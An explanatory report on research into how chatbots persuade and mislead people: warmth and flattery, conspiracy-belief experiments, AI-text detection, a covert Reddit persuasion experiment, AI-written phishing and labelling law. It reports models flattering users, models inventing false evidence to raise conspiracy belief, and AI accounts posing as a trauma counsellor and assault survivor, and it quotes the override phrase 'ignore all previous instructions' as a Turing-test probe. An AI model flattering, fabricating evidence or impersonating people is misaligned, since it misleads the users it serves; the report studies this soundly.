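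Warmth can also make answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so someone choosing a model by those scores would not have noticed the change.

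If warmth makes a chatbot wrong more often and also makes users more likely to believe its false answers, the two effects multiply. Suppose a neutral chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and its user accepts 60% of the errors. The user then forms 6 false beliefs per 100 answers. If a warm version is wrong 25% of the time and the user accepts 70% of the errors, the number rises to 17.5.

Flattery goes further than warmth by telling users that they are right. Training on users' ratings encourages it, and it is easy to accept because users only have to keep believing what they already believe. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked with a flattering chatbot rated it as more capable and as having more integrity. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success.

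But more flattery does not always win more trust. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. People trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (3.73 compared with 4.26) and felt it respected them less. But the ordinary version got the highest average ratings of the four for trust and satisfaction. Users may have become used to some flattery and dislike getting less, but not want more. If so, a developer would risk losing users by removing flattery and gain little by adding to it.

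### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims are easier to support, a chatbot arguing for the truth should persuade people more than one arguing for a falsehood. In the best-known experiment on chatbots arguing for the truth, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that GPT-4 could address obscure versions of the theories and offer counterarguments that few human opponents would have had ready.

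*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with a chatbot reduce these beliefs even when people think the chatbot is human. This suggests that people did not change their minds merely because they thought a machine must be objective. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that people's knowing they are talking to an AI hinders the effect rather than causing it.

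Some of the same researchers later tested whether a chatbot could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. After checking the theories, the researchers classed 91% as false.

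In the first of four studies, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief in a theory by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o, with safeguards, produced similar results and almost never refused to promote a theory.

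People also preferred the chatbot that misled them. In the first study, they said that it had told them more they hadn't heard before and had made better arguments, and their trust in AI rose slightly more than among people whose chatbot had told the truth. (One comparison that pools all four studies has the ratings going the other way. It contradicts the paper's abstract and may be a slip.)

Large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. It moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Many people came to think that a theory might have some truth in it, while a smaller number abandoned one almost entirely.

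The fourth study used newer models and told them that they could invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory as instructed | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory in spite of its instructions, so people who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. When the other three argued against a theory, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. Claude persuaded people at least as well as Gemini did while making less than half the share of false claims, which agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that lying is not what makes a model persuasive. (All four companies have since released newer models.)

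In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, which gave truth an advantage. The model still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it misled people mainly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a fact-checker going claim by claim would find little to object to.

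Experiments with quiz questions can give a misleading impression of how much truth helps. When Claude argued for the right answer in the experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time. When it argued for the wrong answer, they chose that 45.7% of the time. This looks like a large advantage for truth, but people often pick the right answer without any help. Let s be the percentage of questions that quiz takers would get right alone. Then:

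gain from arguing for the right answer = 88.6 − s

gain from arguing for the wrong answer = 45.7 − (100 − s) = s − 54.3

Claude's true and false arguments changed the same number of answers if s, the percentage people would get right working alone, is about 71. If s is higher, its false arguments changed more. For the human persuaders, whose figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, the threshold is about 75%. The raw gap of 43 points therefore mostly reflects what quiz takers already knew or could work out.

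Prior knowledge also seems to explain when truth has an advantage. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, true arguments did clearly better than false ones only with people who had started out confident. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had picked theories they were unsure about, so they knew little that could counter a false claim. People usually ask a chatbot about something because they are unsure about it too.

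### What lasts, and what people do

Most of these experiments measured belief a few minutes after the conversation, when people may still have been caught up in it or felt some obligation to agree with the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. An initial shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4, so the lasting change is much smaller than the headline figures.

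The conspiracy experiments produced no comparable figure for false beliefs, because Costello and colleagues did not want to leave anyone misled. As soon as participants gave their final ratings, a second chatbot told them about the deception and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant had been 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o raised that to 99% with fabricated evidence, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

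Chatbots can therefore reverse the false beliefs they create, at least if the correction comes immediately and addresses every false claim. Most users who believe a false answer never get such a correction, so they are more like the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues did not contact for a month.

A belief can also change without affecting what a person does. In the fourth conspiracy study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, private belief rose by more than 20 points, but the proportion who would publicly support it rose by less than 9, which could be due to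 chance.

The posts were hypothetical, but the pattern is plausible. Sharing a false story can damage a person's reputation, so people may want to be surer before they post something than before they privately believe it. That caution may help limit the spread of conspiracy theories, but someone who changes their diet or sprays a field on a chatbot's advice has no audience to make them hesitate. The quiz takers still followed Claude to the wrong answer 46% of the time, even though they lost money by being wrong.

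### People who choose their own conversations

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much chatbots persuade people, because participants read whatever the experimenter gives them. Outside the laboratory, people can stop reading, and most would rather not have a long argument with a chatbot about a subject like taxation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have.

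A chatbot's effect on average opinion depends heavily on who chooses to talk to it. Suppose a chatbot can move people by 10 points, but only one person in twenty would ever talk to it. Average opinion then moves by half a point. It would move even less if most of those people already agreed with the chatbot, or if other people were talking to chatbots that argued for the other side.

Hackenburg and colleagues have a partial reply. Their participants could have collected their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. But people who sign up for paid surveys are unusually willing to do tasks like this, and leaving early may have felt rude or risky.

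Experience with AI could also make people harder to persuade than they appear in a single session. In the conspiracy studies, frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less than other people, although those who trusted AI more changed theirs more. In the quiz, Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the questions went on. The smaller changes among frequent users and Claude's shrinking advantage both suggest that some of the effect comes from novelty, or from not yet knowing how the chatbot behaves.

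The objection, like Mercier's argument about propaganda, is strongest for politics and much weaker for questions that people bring to a chatbot themselves. The effects of length, confident wording and warmth don't require people to sit through a debate. Steyvers and colleagues found their effects with explanations of about a hundred words, roughly the length of an ordinary reply.

### Labels and verification buttons

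If people judge answers partly by their style, developers could give them better information to judge by. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied labels that show how confident a chatbot is or which sources it used. In eight interviews, people said they wanted to know the chatbot's confidence but disagreed about what a figure such as 85% would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." People who read a label this way would be less likely to check the answer.

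Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Only 14 said they always checked its answers, 39 said they never did, and the rest were in between. They mostly checked by looking things up online or reviewing the sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or finding the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about the snake plant, which needs little water, recommended watering it every day. Most participants also saw a label giving the chatbot's confidence, its sources or both.

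On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63. People who saw a confidence label rated answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. The label and the answer's correctness each made a difference of only 0.15 points.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer had a clear effect on their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence label, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Labels are meant to help people before they know whether an answer is right, so the lack of a clear effect afterwards counts less against labels than it may seem to.

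The small effect beforehand is a more serious problem. But Warren and colleagues put high- and low-confidence labels on right and wrong answers alike, so paying attention to the label could not have made anyone more accurate. Their experiment shows that people don't react strongly to confidence labels, but not how much a reliable label would help. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that a reliable label could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, if they notice and understand it.

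Liao and Sundar tested a more active remedy, a button that let users check whether evidence supported the chatbot's answer. Some participants had to press it before they could continue, and others could choose whether to press it. A third group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and a fourth saw neither the button nor the icon. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and they were also less likely to accept the chatbot's false claims.

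Some of this difference may arise because people who are already suspicious are more likely to press the button. The experiment also included no true answers, so it doesn't show whether people would still trust a true answer after checking it. But nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option, so people evidently use a prominent button next to a health claim far more than the source links in Google's AI summaries, at least the first time they see such a button.

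Making people suspicious of the chatbot itself also reduces its influence, even when the chatbot is right. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus view among economists, with instructions not to fabricate evidence. People who had come to see it as politically biased were less persuaded, and so were more likely to keep their misconceptions.

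## What happens when readers cannot tell who wrote a text

People believe a chatbot less when they see it as biased, but only while they know they are talking to it. Much of what chatbots write reaches readers as web pages, posts or emails with no sign of their source, so readers who distrust chatbots can't tell which texts to discount.

Suppose people write half of all texts and AI writes the other half, and that 95% of the human claims and 70% of the AI claims are true. A reader who can't tell who wrote a text should give every claim an 82.5% chance of being true. That is right on average, but 12.5 points too high for the AI claims and 12.5 points too low for the human ones.

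If the AI texts get worse, so that only half of their claims are true, the reader's trust should fall to 72.5%. The AI texts have become 20 points less reliable but lose only 10 points of trust, and human writers also lose 10 points, although their texts are as reliable as before. If someone used AI to produce one in every hundred of the texts people read, those texts could go from 70% true to entirely false, and readers' trust would fall by only 0.7 points. In Sobel's theory, the fear of losing credibility can keep a source honest, but a source that readers can't identify has almost no credibility of its own to lose.

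Now suppose the reader has a detector that correctly classifies 80% of the texts of each kind. Of the texts it flags as AI-written, 80% really are, so the reader should have 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75% confidence in their claims. Claims in unflagged texts deserve 90% confidence. The difference is 15 points, compared with 25 if the reader knew which kind each text was.

The 95% and 70% figures are invented, and AI may now be more accurate than human writers on many subjects. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, human advisors defending a right answer made false statements far more often than GPT-5 did. Where AI is more accurate, readers who can't tell which texts it wrote trust those texts too little and human texts too much.

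Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss AI claims that people have repeated in their own words. Evans and colleagues imagine a credulous person repeating an AI's claim, a Wikipedia article using that person as a source, and a book relying on the article. The book is written by a human, and its readers could not trace the claim back to an AI. Readers might then need what Evans and colleagues call "a quite general skepticism" to avoid AI falsehoods.

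### How well people and software spot AI

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with students and online workers. When GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When it was given only a basic instruction to seem human, judges picked it 36% of the time.

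Most judges made small talk, but judges were right most often when they wrote something strange to see how the other side would react, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Readers of a web page can't use either method.

Some readers can tell more easily who wrote a text when it is longer. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to judge who wrote a set of non-fiction articles, half of them by journalists and half by AI.

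| Who or what judged | Articles | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who did not write with AI, on average | 60 | 57% | 52% |
| Five people who often wrote with AI, on average | 60 | 93% | 3% |
| Majority vote of those five | 300 | 99% | 0% |
| Pangram (commercial software) | 300 | 98% | 2% |
| GPTZero (commercial software) | 300 | 85% | 1% |
| Binoculars (free software) | 300 | 67% | 1% |

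The inexperienced readers did barely better than guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the experienced readers' 4.4. In the example with two kinds of text, their guesses would be almost useless, because texts they took for AI would deserve 81.9% and the rest 83.2%. They were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone. The experienced readers knew which words AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI.

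Five readers are too few to show how well a typical heavy user of AI can recognize AI text. Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because the first, who edited AI text every day, had done almost perfectly. When OpenAI's o1-pro wrote 30 articles with instructions to sound human, one of the five readers identified none of them as AI-written, though the majority vote identified them all. GPTZero identified 47% of those articles and Binoculars 7%.

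In the Turing test, by contrast, people who often used chatbots were no better at spotting them. Short messages may contain too few of the patterns that identify AI writing, or people may learn more from editing AI text than from chatting with AI.

Most people also struggle to tell AI-generated pictures and voices from real ones. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports on a quiz in which readers of a German newspaper looked at three pairs of pictures and said whether the left one, the right one, both or neither came from AI. They got 28% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random, and about one reader in 40 got all three pairs right. In a 2025 study of cloned voices by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners took a clone and a recording of the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the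 time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial about 60% of the time.

### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages going back to 2019 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

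Counting the pages that a detector flags would give the wrong answer, because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. If both error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

share with AI text = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For instance, a detector that catches 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones might flag 23% of the web. The true share would then be (23 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 24%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with two detectors and separate error rates for different languages, text lengths and kinds of site. They estimated the rate of false alarms from pages dating from before 2022, when almost every flag must have been a mistake.

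A detector that is good enough for estimating how many pages are AI-written can still be unfair to a particular writer. Humans wrote one in six of the pages that this imaginary detector flags. On .gov sites, where Visokay and colleagues put the AI share at 5.8%, humans would have written half of the flagged pages. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no conclusive finding.

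Other estimates differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. The software company Ahrefs found in 2025 that 74% of new web pages included some AI content, according to the title of its study, which *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites. That figure covers only new pages and includes those with just one AI paragraph, while the 24% figure covers old pages too. An audit of 186,000 articles in American newspapers from the summer of 2025 found signs of AI in about 9%.

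AI text probably makes up less than 24% of what people read, because it is most common on sites that few links lead to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and on 11.6% of pages on the most connected ones. But the overall share has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. These figures don't measure how much of the text is false, and many of the pages may be accurate, such as descriptions of a roofing company's services.

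### The experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. Some of the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

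For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. For about a third of the posts, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content, and it appeared after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, as a person's reply might.

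*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that 18% of the personalised replies earned a delta, compared with 17% of replies written without personal details, 9% of those from a model trained on past winning comments, and 3% of human comments. It also reports that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the replies.

The comparison with human comments favors the AI. The 3% figure for humans counts every direct reply, including hasty ones, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. The analysis also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts because they had been deleted. The AI replies without personal details still did better than about 96% of the forum's most successful debaters, which is a fairer comparison.

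Users' silence is also weak evidence that they suspected nothing. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the forum has extensive rules to keep discussions civil. These rules may have discouraged people from calling one another bots.

The invented identities were deceptive, but the persuasion itself was not necessarily so, because a delta doesn't show that the new opinion was false. Someone who gave extra weight to a trauma counsellor's experience was relying on experience that nobody had. Hiding the author kept readers from discounting the text as AI-written, and it also let the AI borrow credibility that belongs to other people.

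The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

### Scams

Scammers depend even more on hiding who they are. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link. Ordinary mass phishing emails got 12% of their recipients to click. Personalized emails got 54%, whether they were written by human experts or by an AI system that researched each target and wrote the message by itself. Mass phishing did worse mostly because it lacked personal details. In a test that Heiding ran with Reuters in 2025, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on emails written with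 chatbots.

Neither test measured whether people who clicked went on to lose money. But AI can make even a low success rate profitable. Suppose that one clicker in 100 loses $1,000. At a click rate of 54%, each email earns $5.40 on average. An expert who spends $10 worth of time on each email would lose money, while a scammer who uses AI to write it for ten cents would make $5.30. If people became so wary that only 2% clicked, far fewer would lose money, but the scammer using AI would still make ten cents per email.

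Checking with a trusted person can also fail if AI can imitate that person. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup suspected that a message about a secret payment was a scam. The employee's doubts went away after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues, and the employee sent the criminals about 25 million US dollars.

### Whether labels help

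Labeling AI-written text might address the problem of hidden authorship. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

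The arguments raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Those labeled as AI-written raised it about one point less than those labeled as human-written, and almost exactly as much as those with no label. Both differences could easily be chance, and the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about three points. The labels also did not clearly change how accurate people thought the argument was. Yet 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Without a label, 39% thought that a person had written the argument, 31% thought that AI had, and the rest were unsure.

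Gallegos and colleagues corrected any factual errors in the arguments, so their experiment can't show whether a label protects people from false claims. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested true and false headlines on almost 5,000 people in the US and the UK. The label "AI-generated" did lower belief in headlines, whether they were true or false and whether AI or humans had written them. It lowered belief about a third as much as the label "false" did. People assumed that AI had written the "AI-generated" headlines without human supervision.

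The label may have mattered in one study and not in the other because readers can judge an argument by its reasons but have little besides the source by which to judge a headline. But the evidence on arguments is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such experiments, includes one in which people found identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, people thought less of an adviser they knew to be AI but were just as willing to use its advice.

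Where a label has any effect, then, it seems to make readers trust a text less without helping them judge it better. They lose out if the AI is good. Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* describes an experiment from before ChatGPT. People played 50 rounds of a game in which both players gain if they keep cooperating. A bot that passed as human was better than people at getting its partners to cooperate. When it played openly as a bot, people cooperated with it less than with another person, and telling them they would do better to treat it as human made no difference.

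Labels also depend on someone applying them. In the earlier example, suppose that only the more careful half of AI users label their texts, and that 85% of their claims are true, compared with 55% for the careless half. The AI average is still 70%. In unlabelled texts, 81.7% of claims are now true, slightly less than the 82.5% before anyone used labels. A reader who takes the lack of a label as proof of a human author will expect 95% to be true, and so will trust the careless users' AI texts more than before.

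Evans and colleagues suggest marking reliable systems instead. Independent bodies would certify AI systems as truthful, companies could sign their systems' statements with a cryptographic key that nobody else has, and a user's own assistant could filter out messages from uncertified systems. Companies with truthful systems would want this mark, whereas a careless user of AI has no reason to want an "AI" label. The scheme would work only as long as the certifiers were competent and honest.

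### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, and to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video the systems generate. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest if they publish it without human review or editorial control, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026).

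These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The only exception was for systems already on the market before August, whose providers had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output. Providers that fail to mark output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Officials are still drafting common technical standards for the marks, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

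Readers can't see a machine-readable mark, so it helps them only if a browser or social network detects it and tells them. The exception for reviewed text is also wide. A researcher read every comment in the Reddit experiment before it was posted, so the organisers of a similar campaign could try to claim the exception. Criminals will presumably ignore the law. It may mainly affect companies that already had a reputation to protect, which is useful but does little about unlabelled texts.

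### When people can dismiss real evidence as fake

General scepticism can also help liars. When people know that AI can fake evidence, a liar can more easily deny a real recording. In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend".

Bayes' rule shows how believing that fakes are common weakens real evidence. Suppose a voter who is 50% sure that a politician took a bribe sees a video that appears to show it. If she thinks that such a video would appear for half of guilty politicians and 1% of innocent ones, she should be 98% sure. If she thinks that fakes have raised the 1% to 10%, she should be 83% sure. Her belief about fakes makes her 15 points less sure of a guilty politician's guilt, even if nobody has ever made a fake. Exaggerated warnings about deepfakes could therefore help guilty politicians as much as real deepfakes do.

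Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling evidence of a scandal misinformation. Their five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 Americans, used real scandals and hypothetical responses from the politicians. Politicians kept more support by making this claim about a written report than by staying silent or apologising, but the claim mostly failed when the evidence was a video. The false claims did not lower general trust in the media. The experiments date from before convincing AI video was cheap to make, so denying a video may work better now.

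### A newspaper that kept more subscribers

Distrust need not hurt every source equally. Suppose a good newspaper gets 5% of its stories wrong and a rumour site gets 20% wrong. AI fakes then raise the site's error rate to 30%, but the newspaper's only to 8%, because it checks its pictures. The gap between them has grown from 15 percentage points to 22, so a sensible reader could trust the newspaper slightly less than before and still value it more.

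Campante and colleagues tested a theory of this kind with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took either the quiz about spotting AI pictures or one that asked in which countries real news pictures had been taken. Readers got 88% of the questions about countries right.

The AI quiz increased readers' worry about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered their trust in every outlet the survey asked about, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. Trust in that newspaper fell by 0.02 from about 2.9, on a scale that ends at 3. But over the next three days, these readers visited its pages about 2.5% more often than the other group. After five months, roughly 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with roughly 4% of the other group.

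Those differences are small, and the extra visits came mainly from people who already read the newspaper heavily. The newspaper also ran the quiz, which may have made the paper look like part of the solution. A warning from another source might not have sent readers to any particular outlet. Visits and subscriptions don't show whether anyone ended up with fewer false beliefs, though moving from rumours to a newspaper that checks its facts would presumably help. In a smaller follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample, the quiz had no clear effect on worry about misinformation.

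If the result holds up, it suggests how readers could still trust texts when they can't identify most authors. They can ask who vouches for a text instead of whether AI wrote it, because a publisher that vouches for a text risks its reputation either way. This works for news, which has established publishers, but helps less with an anonymous review or a stranger's advice on a forum.

### Whether the fears are overstated

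Much of the worry about unidentified AI text concerns elections. Simon and Altay concluded that AI had no large effect on the 2024 elections, and a good deal of evidence supports them. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in that year's UK general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 known uses of AI in elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

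These numbers are low because people have limited attention, and producing more text does not give them more time to read it. Most AI text sits on little-visited parts of the web, which is consistent with its being easy to produce but hard to get anyone to read. *Echoes of Doubt*, an article on teaching people to recognise AI disinformation, cites evidence that people meet misinformation online less often than commonly assumed, although public concern about it is high. It warns that AI may heighten this concern and so damage trust in democratic institutions, in which case the concern could do more harm than the misinformation itself.

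But the evidence from 2024 is two years old, and the models have improved a great deal since. The counts also include only the AI content that somebody recognised. Fact-checkers look into a deepfake of a prime minister, but not a plausible comment from an invented trauma counsellor. A survey of viral fakes would have missed all 1,783 AI comments on r/ChangeMyView, because only the researchers running the bots knew about them.
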